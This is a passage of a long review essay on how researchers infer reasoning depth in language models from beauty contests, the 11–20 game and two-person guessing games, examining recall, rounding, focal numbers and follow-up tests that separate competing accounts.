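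The other exception is the model with 3 billion parameters, whose answers depended on how precisely its parameters were stored. Its guesses averaged about 0.91 with four bits per parameter, 44.5 with eight and 39.2 with sixteen. The standard formula converts these averages to reasoning levels of 9.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Teo treats the 0.91 as an artefact of the compression, which is surely right. But a researcher who had tested only the four-bit version might have reported that the model reasoned extremely deeply.

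Teo kept the rules of the beauty contest the same and based the conclusion about retrieval on a public goods game. In this game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group receives 1.6 in total. In one version, the players knew there would be ten rounds, and in another, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

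The 32-billion model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end of the game was uncertain. Theory predicts this, since cooperation can be worthwhile only if there may be later rounds. But when the prompt identified the round as the last of ten, the model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one, even though there were no later rounds to influence. Teo infers that the model responds to the type of game, finite or open-ended, and does not work out what its position in the game implies.

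That is a reasonable interpretation of the public goods results, but it doesn't readily extend to a guess of 22. People also keep contributing something in the last round, out of fairness or habit, and training models to be helpful may have a similar effect. The same model also adjusted to numbers in the prompt, adding between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens for each extra token the others contributed, much as people do. The study is a working draft by one researcher on one family of models, and Teo acknowledges that it describes the models' behaviour and not their internal computation. Teo also mentions a benchmark in which larger models did stop cooperating in the last round.

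*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a companion paper, sets out the theory behind this. It argues that models solve well-known games by retrieving and recombining published solutions, and therefore match the standard theoretical prediction, while people deviate from it because their capacity to compute is limited. This is hard to test in the beauty contest because the paper allows the standard prediction to be the Nash equilibrium, a level-k choice or a quantal response, depending on the game, so a model that answers 0, 22 or 33 could match one of them. The prediction is more specific for unfamiliar games, where a model should deviate from theory in a way that reflects its training text.

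### Changing familiar games and inventing new ones

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) altered the Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock–Paper–Scissors, two games that appear in every model's training data. They tested changes to the names separately from changes to the payoffs. Their models included several versions of Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large.

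In Rock–Paper–Scissors, the change of names reverses who wins, so scissors beat rock and rock beats paper. A model that repeats "paper beats rock" will now lose, but a player who reads the rules has no extra work to do. The change of payoffs triples the points at stake when rock meets paper. This shifts the equilibrium from playing each option a third of the time to playing 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors, because at those frequencies all three options earn an average of zero. An opponent can exploit a player who sticks to the memorised thirds by always playing paper, which wins 3 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, for an average gain of two-thirds of a point per round.

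Georgousis and colleagues conclude that the models have limited ability to respond to altered incentives and carry strategies over to altered games. This broadly supports the recall account. The results with reversed names are harder to interpret, though, because the names contradict something the player has known for years. People would probably slip too, and such a slip doesn't mean that the player can't reason about the game.

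Researchers can avoid familiar games by having a computer generate new ones. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses payoff tables filled with random whole numbers from −9 to 9. One player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and one gains what the other loses. The model had to give the equilibrium probabilities for both players. Nie and colleagues measured how much the players could gain in total by switching to their best responses, which is zero only at an equilibrium. They counted a game as solved if this gain, scaled to the size of the payoffs, was below 0.10 for the best of four answers.

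Most of the tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model by 2026 standards. Nie and colleagues report that it handled textbook games perfectly. The table compares its results on random games with those of two simple rules that require no reasoning about the opponent.

| Player | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B as released | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| The same, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% |
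| Every option equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| The single option with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

The released model did worse than the worst-case rule at every size. Solved examples made it do even worse, and Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples led the model to match templates instead of computing. These results are fairly strong evidence that success on famous games can come from memory.

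But the two sets of games differed in difficulty as well as familiarity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the right answer is a single action, while many of the random games call for exact probabilities, which are much harder to find. The models also had to reply in a strict format with only the probabilities, which seems to have left them no room to write out the working that a person would also need to do well on a 5×5 game.

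By contrast, the model in the last row of the table can't have remembered its answers to the 5×5 games. It was trained only on games of the two smallest sizes, yet it solved most of the 5×5 games, which a computer had newly generated. Reordering the rows and columns hardly affected its results, as one would expect from a general method. Nie and colleagues also hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding options that no sensible player would use. The trained models solved about 95% of these, but only about 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. They had learned a method that covers most of the rules, up to a certain size.

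*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) also generates its games by computer, partly because models may soon reach the top score on any fixed set of famous games.

### A contest with its equilibrium at 60

A small change to the guessing game exposes both recalled numbers and recalled recipes. Let the target be two-thirds of the average, plus 20. If everybody chooses x, the target is also x when

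x = (2/3)x + 20

which gives x = 60. This is the equilibrium, and it lies in the middle of the range instead of at the bottom. A level-1 player who expects an average of 50 now answers two-thirds of 50 plus 20, or 53.3. A level-2 player applies the same rule to 53.3, and so on. In general,

guess of level k = 60 − 10 × (2/3)^k

| Player | Standard game | Two-thirds of the average, plus 20 |
|---|---|---|
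| Recalled number | 22 | 22 |
| Recalled recipe, 50 × 2/3 × 2/3 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| The same recipe, with 20 added at the end | – | 42.2 |
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 55.6 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 57.0 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 60 |

A guess of 22 now stands out, because it would be right only for a player who expects an average of 3. A guess of 0 is even stranger, since the target can never be below 20. A model that recalls 22.2 and then adds 20 guesses 42.2, which is far from the guess at any reasoning level.

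In the changed game, however, the levels are so close together that they are almost impossible to tell apart. The gap between levels 1 and 2 is 2.2, compared with 11.1 in the standard game. Suppose again that level-1 players are twice as common as level-2 players and that guesses vary around their targets with a standard deviation of 5. In the standard game, a guess of 22 raised the probability of level 2 from 0.33 to 0.87. In the changed game, a guess exactly on the level-2 number raises it only to 0.36. A researcher would need 25 times as many guesses as in the standard game to separate the averages of the two levels equally well.

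Differences between anchors would hide the differences between levels. Wang and colleagues found an average anchor of 57.6 among their subjects. A level-1 player who starts there answers 58.4, which a researcher who assumes a starting point of 50 would place between levels 4 and 5.

The levels are close together because the equilibrium is only 10 away from the usual anchor, and a different constant would spread them out. If the target is two-thirds of the average plus 30, the equilibrium is 90, and levels 1 to 3 answer 63.3, 72.2 and 78.1. The gap between the first two levels is 8.9, nearly as wide as in the standard game, and a recalled answer of 22 is still well below any possible target.

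Neither version rules out every kind of recall. Solving x = (2/3)x + 20 takes only school algebra, and a model that has learned to look for such a fixed point can answer 60 without reasoning about whether the other players will find it.

### Why failing a changed game proves little

People learn answers too. Some of the experts in Alekseenko and colleagues' data had presumably taught the game or read about it, and nobody discards their guesses for that reason. But experimenters can, and often do, recruit students who have not taken a course in game theory, while a language model trained on no text about the game is hard to find.

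A player who is reasoning can also use memory. The player who answered 24.5 recalled the average guess of Nagel's students, used it as a forecast, and calculated a reply to it.

A model can answer a changed game wrongly for many reasons besides dependence on memory. The new rules may need harder arithmetic, as the added constant does, or the researcher may have explained them badly. The answer may also be in the wrong format. Nie and colleagues tried a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which solved about 1% of the games, but their software could read only 8% of its replies. They rightly decline to treat this as a test of its reasoning.

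Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* that models often struggle with altered scenarios, but that it remains unclear which factors are most responsible. Testing people on the same altered game would help, because if the change confuses them too, a model's failure is little evidence that it was recalling an answer to the original game.

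A correct guess in a new game is better evidence about recall than a wrong one, because a memorised answer to one game will rarely be correct in another. A memorised 22 cannot explain why most of Kader and Lee's models raised their guesses to 100 at p = 4/3, or why o1-preview chose numbers near 0 against a single opponent. A model could still produce either result by recalling a rule, such as "multiply the last average by p" or "with two players, choose 0", so these results are stronger evidence against recalled numbers than against recall in general.

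### Looking in the training text

A researcher could test the recall account directly by searching a model's training text for the game and counting how often 33, 22 and 0 follow it. The counts would also supply the prediction that the account now lacks, which is that a model will favour the number most common in its own training text. If models trained on different texts did this, that would be good evidence that they were recalling the number.

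Almost nobody outside the companies can search the training text of the models in these studies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish theirs, and Alibaba releases Qwen's parameters but not the text it was trained on. Asking a model to recite the rules, as Gao and colleagues did, is a substitute for a search. A few research models, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, do come with their training text, but no published study of guessing games appears to have searched it.

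Finding the answer in the training text would only show that it was available to the model. To show that the text causes the guess, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with the passages about the game and one without, and compare their guesses. The copy trained without them might still answer 22, either by working it out or by using an idea learned from similar games. Training a large model twice for one experiment would be very expensive, though a small model might be enough.

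The reverse experiment is much easier, and Gao and colleagues ran a version of it with the 11–20 game. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the choices people had made in the original study and the reasons they had given. Its requests became statistically indistinguishable from the human players'. A researcher who fitted levels to these requests would find roughly the human mixture of reasoning depths, although the model had learned it from other people's answers.

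## How ranges, whole numbers and focal numbers make levels coincide

Even if a researcher knew that a language model reasons in levels, starts from 50 and makes no mistakes, the model's answer might not be enough to determine its level, because under some rules several levels choose the same number.

### A separate action for every level

Zhang and Sarkar formally define the requirement that no two levels share an action. A game has what they call level-K distinguishability if a(j) and a(k) differ for every two different levels j and k from 0 to K, where a(k) is the action of a level-k player.

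They also prove a limit on K. If the sequence a(0), a(1), a(2) and so on reaches only R different actions, the game can separate levels up to R − 1 at most. The R + 1 levels from 0 to R have only R actions between them, so at least two must choose the same action.

The 11–20 game has only ten requests, so it separates levels only up to level 9. When each level's action depends only on the action one level below, any game with a finite number of actions reaches such a limit, because the first repeated action starts a cycle and no new action can appear after it.

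R counts the actions the levels reach, which can be far fewer than the rules allow. Zhang and Sarkar's version of the 11–20 game allows 21 requests, from 50 to 70, but pays its main bonus for being exactly two below the opponent. The levels therefore go 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50. They use 11 of the 21 requests, so the limit is level 10.

Levels can be much harder to tell apart in bargaining games. In Zhang and Sarkar's example, two players each claim part of a shared pool. They receive what they claimed if the pool can cover both claims, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the pool is ten coins and a level-0 player claims seven. A level-1 player claims the remaining three, and a level-2 player, who expects a claim of three, claims seven. Every even level claims seven and every odd level claims three, so a claim of seven cannot distinguish a player who has not thought at all from one who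 has thought two steps ahead. If a level-0 player claims five instead, players at every level claim five.

The example simplifies a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure reasoning depth in language models. Players in that game exchange offers, and a series of offers may reveal more than a single claim.

### Rounding

People mostly answer the p-beauty contest in whole numbers, and some versions require them. The class game in *beauty contests*, a set of Brown University lecture notes, allows only whole numbers from 0 to 100. The table shows how rounding affects the level-k guesses for p = 2/3.

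| Level | Exact guess | Nearest whole number | Rounded at every step | Nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.33 | 33 | 33 | 35 |
| 2 | 22.22 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| 3 | 14.81 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 9.88 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.58 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2.93 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
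| 11 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rounding to whole numbers makes levels coincide only from level 9 up, which is above the levels that people usually reach. Levels 9, 10 and 11 all round to 1, and every level from 12 up rounds to 0.

A player who rounds at every step never gets to 0, because two-thirds of 1 is 0.67, which rounds back to 1. With whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, so this player has still reached an equilibrium. If one player in a group of eleven switches from 1 to 0, the target becomes 0.61, and the ten who stayed at 1 are closer to it.

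A guess of 1 can therefore come from a player at level 9, 10 or 11, from a higher-level player who rounds at each step, or from a player in equilibrium. A researcher who takes 0 to be the only equilibrium would score all of these players as falling short of it. The overlap grows as p approaches 1. *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games* (Seel and Tsakas, 2017) gives a formula for the equilibria when players choose from a fixed list of numbers. With eleven players and p = 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which everybody chooses 0, and likewise for 1, 2, 3 and 4.

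Rounding to the nearest five makes levels even harder to tell apart. Levels 5, 6 and 7 all round to 5, and all higher levels round to 0. In Kim's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median guess against other AI models was 5. The usual formula converts that guess to 5.7 steps of reasoning, which rounds to level 6, but a level-5 or level-7 player who rounds to the nearest five would also guess 5.

Whole numbers also hide how a player reached an answer. A level-2 player who keeps the fractions says 22.2, while one who first rounds 33.3 to 33 says 22. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, players at the highest steps say about 22.3, which also rounds to 22. Human guesses vary too much for such small differences to matter, but some language models' guesses vary much less. If the prompt had required whole numbers, the 44.44 from Teo's largest Qwen model would have become 44, which would have removed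 the best clue that the model was following a formula.

### Limits on the range

When p is 4/3, level 2 guesses 88.9 and level 3 would guess 118.5, but the rules cap guesses at 100. Every level from 3 up therefore chooses 100, so the levels produce only four different guesses. Everyone choosing 100 is also an equilibrium, so a player who expects the others to choose 100 makes the same guess as these levels.

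In Kader and Lee's level-k fit, the level 3, level 4 and equilibrium types all predict 100 at p = 4/3, so more answers could not show how to divide the guesses near 100 among them. This mattered little in practice because the models rarely guessed that high in the one-shot game.

Kader and Lee also describe 100 as the only equilibrium at p = 4/3, but everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium too. If one of eleven players switches from 0 to 10, the average rises to 0.9 and the target to 1.2, which is closer to 0 than to 10, so that player loses. Seel and Tsakas show that with whole numbers, in groups the size of Nagel's, a player looking for bad guesses to rule out at p = 4/3 finds none. They call this kind of game the "experimenter's nightmare" because a perfectly rational player could defend any number.

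Limits cause a different problem in the two-person guessing games that Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed in 2006 and Kader and Lee gave to language models. Each player has a range and a multiplier, which both players know. A player earns more the closer their guess is to their own multiplier times the other's guess, so there is always exactly one best response. If that product lies outside the player's range, the best response is the nearest limit.

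In one of these games, player A has a range of 100 to 900 and a multiplier of 0.5, while player B has a range of 100 to 500 and a multiplier of 1.5. Level 0 is the middle of the range.

| Level | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 |
| 1 | 150 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 | 225 |
| 3 | 112.5 | 375 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 168.8 |
| 5 | **100** | 281.3 |
| 6 | 140.6 | **150** |
| 7 | **100** | 210.9 |
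| 8 | 105.5 | **150** |
| 9 | **100** | 158.2 |
| 10 and above | **100** | **150** |

The numbers in bold are the equilibrium guesses. At level 1, player B's ideal guess is 1.5 × 500 = 750, but the top of B's range is 500, so B guesses 500. At level 5, player A's ideal guess is half of 168.8, or 84.4, but the bottom of A's range is 100, so A guesses 100. At level 6, player A expects player B to guess 281.3 and so guesses 140.6. A guess of 100 from player A therefore fits equilibrium, level 5, level 7 and every level from 9 up.

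Kader and Lee's table of predictions stops where each sequence first meets the equilibrium, so it does not show the sequence leaving again. Across their 16 games, the sequences first meet the equilibrium at levels ranging from 1 to 11. This happens at level 1 for a player with a range of 300 to 500 and a multiplier of 1.5 whose opponent can guess up to 900. The level 1 player expects the opponent to guess 600 and wants to answer 900, but can go no higher than 500. The equilibrium guess is also 500, so this choice cannot distinguish one step of reasoning from unlimited reasoning.

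Whether a game separates the levels depends on the theory as well as on the rules. The cognitive hierarchy model makes the levels harder to tell apart even where no limit applies. With τ = 1.5, player A's guesses at steps 2 to 5 are 210, 212.3, 210.5 and 209.7, all within three points of one another on an 800-point range. Under the level-k model, the guesses at levels 2 to 5 are at least 12.5 points apart.

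### Many winning answers

In the p-beauty contest, a player can earn the full prize without hitting the target. Against ten opponents at 50, a lower guess x makes the average (500 + x)/11 and wins if the target is below the midpoint between x and 50:

(2/3) × (500 + x)/11 < (x + 50)/2

This is true whenever x is above 12.1. The guesses for levels 1, 2 and 3 (33.3, 22.2 and 14.8) all lie between 12.1 and 50, so each wins. A player who correctly takes a single step of reasoning can therefore be labelled level 1, 2 or 3.

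The lower limit rises with the size of the group. If there are n players and the others all choose c, the player must guess above c × (n − 4)/(3n − 4) to win. In a very large group this limit approaches a third of c, or 16.7 when c is 50. When everyone else chooses 50, a guess of 22 therefore wins in a group of any size, while 14.8 wins only in groups of up to 25.

The range of possible choices widens with each level. In a group of eleven restricted to whole numbers, a level-1 player can choose anything from 13 to 49. A level-2 player who expects the others to choose 13 can go as low as 4, and one who expects 49 can choose 48. If each level undercuts the last by one, the choices are 50, 49, 48 and so on, reaching 22 at level 28. So 22 is an exact best response for some player at every level from 1 to 28.

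Breitmoser (2012) criticizes the standard ladder in *Strategic reasoning in p-beauty contests*, arguing that players who strictly best respond at each step do not make guesses close to 50 × p^k. Breitmoser's related working paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning versus Iterated Reasoning in p-Beauty Contest Guessing Games*, adds that the sequence of best responses is not unique even when the theory requires players to be cautious. Modelling the best responses exactly also makes the theory fit people's guesses considerably worse.

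A researcher can add a rule for choosing among several best responses. Zhang and Sarkar take the smallest, although they designed their games so that the rule never affects the levels they test. In the eleven-player contest, this rule would produce the ladder 50, 13, 4, 1. The 13 is one step from 50 on this ladder, but the usual formula would count it as level 3.

Breitmoser also shows that guessing the expected target is not always a best response. Suppose a player in a group of eleven thinks there is a 60% chance that all the others will choose 10 and a 40% chance that they will all choose 50. The expected target is about 17, but a guess of 17 wins only if the others choose 50. A guess of 5 is better because it wins if they choose 10, which is more likely. The example is extreme because the opponents all choose the same number.

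Even when the player knows everyone else's number, several guesses may win. In Kader and Lee's check of the models' understanding, the ten opponents' guesses were 0, 18, 21, 33, 37, 43, 50, 50, 70 and 80. With p = 2/3, any whole number from 22 to 31 wins. Nagel's intervals would put 22 to 25 at level 2, 30 and 31 at level 1, and 26 to 29 at no level. Yet all ten answers win the same prize, and none requires a belief about how others reason. With p = 1/2 and the same opponents' guesses, only 19 and 20 win, because the number of winning answers depends on the size of the gap between the opponents' guesses around the target.

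Finally, Breitmoser argues that quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection also fit the players whom researchers usually place at levels 2 to 4, and his estimates from six data sets support this. If so, a guess of 22 may come from somebody who reasons without a fixed limit and allows for noise in other players' choices. The separate peaks in Nagel's data count against this explanation, as they do against others based on noise.

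### Different reasoning, the same number

A player can reach 22.2 without thinking about levels. She notices that the target cannot exceed 66.7 and concludes that nobody sensible will guess higher. She has no idea what people will choose below that, so she treats the remaining numbers as equally likely. Their average is 33.3, and two-thirds of this is 22.2.

The match with level 2 is one case of a general pattern. After r rounds of ruling out high numbers, the ceiling is 100 × p^r and the average of what remains is 50 × p^r. The player multiplies this average by p and gets 50 × p^(r+1), which is the guess of level r + 1. This works for every p below 1, so changing p from 2/3 to 1/2 does not separate the two kinds of reasoning, even though they involve quite different beliefs. The level-2 player thinks the others all reason one step, while the player who rules out high numbers once thinks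 only that the others avoid foolish guesses.

A multiplier above 1 separates a player who eliminates numbers from a level-2 player. At p = 4/3 no number can be ruled out, so the eliminating player stays at 66.7 however long she thinks, while the level-2 player chooses 88.9. The median of 66 among Nagel's students fits the eliminating player and level 1 equally well.

A player can also reach a high level's action by a shortcut. Zhang and Sarkar note that when the action changes by a constant amount from each level to the next, a player who has worked out the first step can extend the pattern. In the 11–20 game, a player who sees after one step of reasoning that each level requests one less can subtract 7 from 20 and request 13, the level-7 action, without forming seven layers of beliefs.

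In the 11–20 game, equilibrium play overlaps with the levels too. In equilibrium, a player must be indifferent between all the requests they sometimes make. A request of 20 always pays 20, so each of the others must pay 20 on average as well. For a request of 19, this means

19 + 20 × (chance that the opponent requests 20) = 20

so the opponent must request 20 with a chance of 5%. The other equilibrium percentages follow in the same way, and they stop at 15 because a request of 14 would pay only 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19.

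Every request from 15 to 20 is thus both an equilibrium choice and the choice of one of the levels from 0 to 5. A request of 15, for example, is the level-5 choice and one of the two most common equilibrium choices. Kader and Lee instead treat requests of 15 and below as random, with no reasoning behind them, because few people in the original experiment went below 15.

Kader and Lee leave the equilibrium out of their analysis of this game because they ask for a single request each time, not a set of probabilities. But they ask each model 100 times, so they could compare the frequencies of its requests with the equilibrium percentages.

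Careful reasoning can also lead to the level-0 request. In one test, Zhang and Sarkar showed models 30 past requests from an opponent who usually asked for 52, in a version of the game with requests from 50 to 70. The level-10 reply is 50, which pays 74 if the opponent asks for 52. In 64 of 80 trials the models asked for 70, the level-0 request, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back on the default. But the formula that generated the opponent's requests gave 52 a probability of only about 76%, so a request of 50 pays about 68 on average, while a request of 70 pays 70 for certain. In those 64 trials the models chose the better of the two requests, although a count of levels would put them at level 0.

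### Numbers that stand out

A focal number attracts guesses because people notice it easily. In this contest, several focal numbers lie on or near the ladder:

| Number | Why it stands out | How a count of levels reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Midpoint of the range | Level 0 |
| 33 | A third of 100 | Level 1 |
| 25 | A quarter of 100, and half of 50 | Level 2, by Nagel's interval |
| 20 | A round number | Level 2, by Nagel's interval |
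| 67 | Two-thirds of 100, suggested by the fraction in the rules | Level 1 when p is 4/3 |

Nagel's intervals cover 24 of the 38 whole numbers from 13 to 50, or 63%, but they cover seven of the eight multiples of five in that range, all except 40. If people picked randomly among those multiples of five, without reasoning in levels, 88% of their guesses would fall in the intervals. A preference for round numbers could therefore explain part of the excess that Nagel found over random guessing.

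A preference for round numbers cannot explain everything, because the newspaper readers' guesses peaked around 22 and Nagel's students changed their guesses when p changed. The concern is greater for language models, because the 21 models in Kim's study that guessed lower against AI than against humans had a median guess of 20 against humans. They may have expected an average of 30, rounded 22.2 down, or favoured 20 for its own sake.

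Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) present evidence in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* that language models respond to more than the payoffs. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games, including the beauty contest, changing the story but not the payoffs. For each model, they used some of the descriptions to fit a simple formula that predicted its choices from the numbers in the game. They then tested the formula on a new description and compared it with one fitted directly to that description.

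The comparison gives a distance between 0, for no difference, and 1, for no overlap. The distance averaged about 0.20 for the beauty contest across four small and mid-sized models, compared with 0.05 for choices between lotteries. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a smaller distance in the beauty contest, 0.13. Asking the other models to write out their reasoning reduced their distance by only about 5%.

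Dong and colleagues also searched the reasoning texts for typical phrases. In the beauty contest, about 85% of the texts contained phrases about anchors or rules of thumb, and about 66% contained phrases about strategy or equilibrium. This suggests that starting numbers play a large part, but it does not show that models pick a number because it stands out, because anyone who reasons in levels also has to start from an anchor and would probably say so. The distance measure does not settle the question either. It shows that the wording affects choices, but it does not show which numbers attract them.

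A researcher could reduce the overlap by choosing a multiplier that puts the levels on less familiar numbers. With p = 0.58, levels 1 and 2 are 29 and 16.8, which are neither round numbers nor familiar fractions of 100. Guesses of 20, 25 or 33 would then suggest something other than exact level-k reasoning from 50. With p = 1/2, which many experiments use, levels 0 and 1 are 50 and 25, both focal numbers.

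### Which coincidences more answers can resolve

Repeating the question helps distinguish two accounts that allow the same answer but predict different frequencies for it. An error-free level-2 player in the 11–20 game requests 18 every time, while an equilibrium player does so 15% of the time. A single 18 favours level 2 by 6.7 to 1, and three in a row favour it by almost 300 to 1.

Pooling the answers of many players can again make levels of reasoning indistinguishable from equilibrium play. If 5% of people are at level 0, 10% at level 1, 15% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and 25% each at levels 4 and 5, their requests have exactly the equilibrium frequencies, however large the group is. A researcher can tell the two apart by asking each person several times, because somebody at level 2 keeps requesting 18, while somebody who randomises varies their requests. This doesn't work with one language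 model in separate conversations, because there are no individuals to ask again. A model that switches between levels in these proportions produces the same frequencies as one that randomises.

This coincidence does not arise with people. In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, 77% of choices in the original order were at levels 1 to 3, while equilibrium predicts 45%.

Noise can make rounded answers more informative. A level-5 player aims at 6.6 and a level-7 player at 2.9, so without noise both round to 5 every time, and a million answers would not separate them. Now let the aim vary from one conversation to the next with a standard deviation of 2 before the player rounds to the nearest five:

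| Answer after rounding | Level 5 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 42% |
| 5 | 66% | 57% |
| 10 or more | 32% | 1% |

A few dozen answers would now be enough to tell the two levels apart, provided the researcher knows roughly how noisy the player is. Setting a model's temperature to zero would discard this information.

We cannot distinguish a level-2 player from a player who rules out guesses above 66.7 by collecting more answers, because both aim at 22.2 and will answer alike if they make similar errors. More answers also cannot show whether a model keeps saying 20 because it is a round number or because the model expects people to average 30.

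## What further observations separate the accounts

If repeating a question cannot separate two accounts, a researcher has to ask one to which they predict different answers. It helps to work out the predictions first, because many changes to the question that look like tests still leave some of the accounts predicting the same answer.

### Follow-up questions for a model that said 22

Five players could all have answered 22 in the standard game for different reasons. One reasons two steps from 50 and can go no further. Another reasons one step, aims at 33 and misses. Another knows the equilibrium but expects the others to average a third of the range. The last two rely on recall. One repeats the number 22, and the other multiplies the midpoint of the range by p twice. The table shows what each would answer after a change to the rules or the opponents.

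| Change | Two-step limit | Noisy one-step player | Knows the equilibrium | Recalled number | Recalled recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | around 33.3 | 22.2 | 22 | 22.2 |
| Range of 0 to 200 | 44.4 | around 66.7 | 44.4 | 22 | 44.4 |
| p = 1/2 | 12.5 | around 25 | 12.5 to 16.7 | 22 | 12.5 |
| Others choose at random | 33.3 | around 33.3 | 33.3 | 22 | 22.2 |
| Others reason three steps | 22.2 | around 33.3 | 9.9 | 22 | 22.2 |

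Doubling the range exposes a recalled number, but it is less reliable for telling two-step reasoning from one-step reasoning with errors. If the one-step player's errors have a standard deviation of 10 in both games, an answer of 44 favours two steps over one by almost 12 to 1, compared with less than 2 to 1 for an answer of 22 in the standard game. But if the errors double along with the range, the ratio stays below 2 to 1, and the researcher still needs repeated answers.

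A model told that the other players choose at random will answer 33 if it reasons about them, but will still answer 22 if it relies on either kind of recall. The reasoning takes only one step, as with Agranov and colleagues' computer opponents, so this question cannot distinguish a player limited to two steps from one who knows the equilibrium.

Opponents who reason three steps do separate those two players, but only if the description leaves out the number such opponents choose. A player told that the others will choose 15 needs only one multiplication to answer 10.

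Three questions therefore separate all five players. The player who knows the equilibrium would answer 44, 33 and 10, and the player with a two-step limit would answer 44, 33 and 22. The player who follows the recipe would answer 44, 22 and 22, and the player who recalls a number would answer 22 every time. The noisy player's answers would scatter around 67, 33 and 33.

Some accounts still predict the same choices. A player who takes one step from a third of the range chooses 44 when the range doubles and 33 against random opponents. A two-step player and a player who rules out high numbers once make the same choices.

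### Why halving is a poor test

Setting p to 1/2 is a weak test for memorised answers, because the level-1 guess is then 25, only 3 away from a recalled 22. Nagel's interval for level 1 at p = 1/2 runs from 21 to 30, so her method would count the repeated 22 as one step of reasoning. A researcher would conclude that the model's depth had fallen from two steps to one, even though the model had given the same answer both times. All six of Kader and Lee's estimates fell with the change to p = 1/2, and repeated answers may explain part of the fall.

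A multiplier of 1/4 separates the accounts better. Levels 1 and 2 are then 12.5 and 3.1, and a recalled 22 belongs to no level under Nagel's method. Changing two rules at once can make the accounts harder to separate. With a range of 0 to 200 and p = 1/2, levels 1 and 2 are 50 and 25, so a recalled 50 looks like one step of reasoning and a recalled 22 looks like roughly two.

### Many games for one player

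Even a well-chosen follow-up question produces only one number, which a noisy player may choose by chance. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, had each person play 16 games with different ranges and multipliers, so that each way of reasoning predicts a list of 16 numbers.

A player earns 300 points for guessing exactly their multiplier times the other player's guess, 190 for missing that target by 100, and 50 for missing it by 500.

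The table shows the predictions for three roles. Roles A and B are the two sides of the game described earlier. A can guess from 100 to 900 and has a multiplier of 0.5, while B can guess from 100 to 500 and has a multiplier of 1.5. Role C combines limits and multipliers from the same experiment. In C's game, both players can guess from 300 to 900, and C's multiplier is 0.7 while the opponent's is 1.3.

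| Way of reasoning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 150 | 500 | 420 |
| Level 2 | 250 | 225 | 546 |
| Level 3 | 112.5 | 375 | 382.2 |
| Rule out the opponent's bad guesses once, then reply to the average of the rest | 162.5 | 262.5 | 451.5 |
| Equilibrium | 100 | 150 | 300 |

Somebody who answers 250, 225 and 546 is almost certainly using the level-2 calculation. Random guesses would land within half a point of all three numbers about once in 192 million attempts, and a memorised number could not plausibly produce this pattern either.

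The games also separate level-2 reasoning from ruling out dominated guesses, which lead to the same guess in the p-beauty contest whenever p is below 1. When player A aims for half of B's guess and B aims for 1.5 times A's, A can rule out any guess by B below 150. B's remaining guesses, from 150 to 500, average 325, so A guesses 162.5. A level-2 player in A's role guesses 250.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford recorded players' guesses and also tracked which ranges and multipliers they looked up on a screen, the only place these were shown. A level-1 player needs only her own multiplier and the opponent's range. A level-2 player also needs the opponent's multiplier, so a player who never looks it up cannot be calculating the level-2 guess. From the guesses and searches, Costa-Gomes and Crawford conclude that most people understood the games and tried to earn as much as they could, but that many had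 too simple a picture of the other player. A researcher could run the same test on a language model by making it request each number through a software tool.

A full set of level-2 guesses still doesn't show why the player stopped at two steps. She may be unable to go further, or she may expect opponents to reason only one step. *Studying Cognition via Information Search*, a set of slides on this research, mentions additional treatments with robots and trained subjects. If people can follow a deeper rule once they are taught it, they are less likely to have stopped early because they lacked the ability.

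### The same 16 games with language models

Kader and Lee gave the 16 games to language models and collected 100 sets of answers from each. They first checked whether the models could name the best reply to a given guess. They excluded GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got nearly all of these questions wrong despite having passed the equivalent check in the p-beauty contest. The table compares the estimated average number of steps, τ, in the two kinds of game.

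| Player | Standard p-beauty contest | 16 guessing games | 95% interval, guessing games |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.78 to 4.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.00 | 1.94 | 1.29 to 2.91 |
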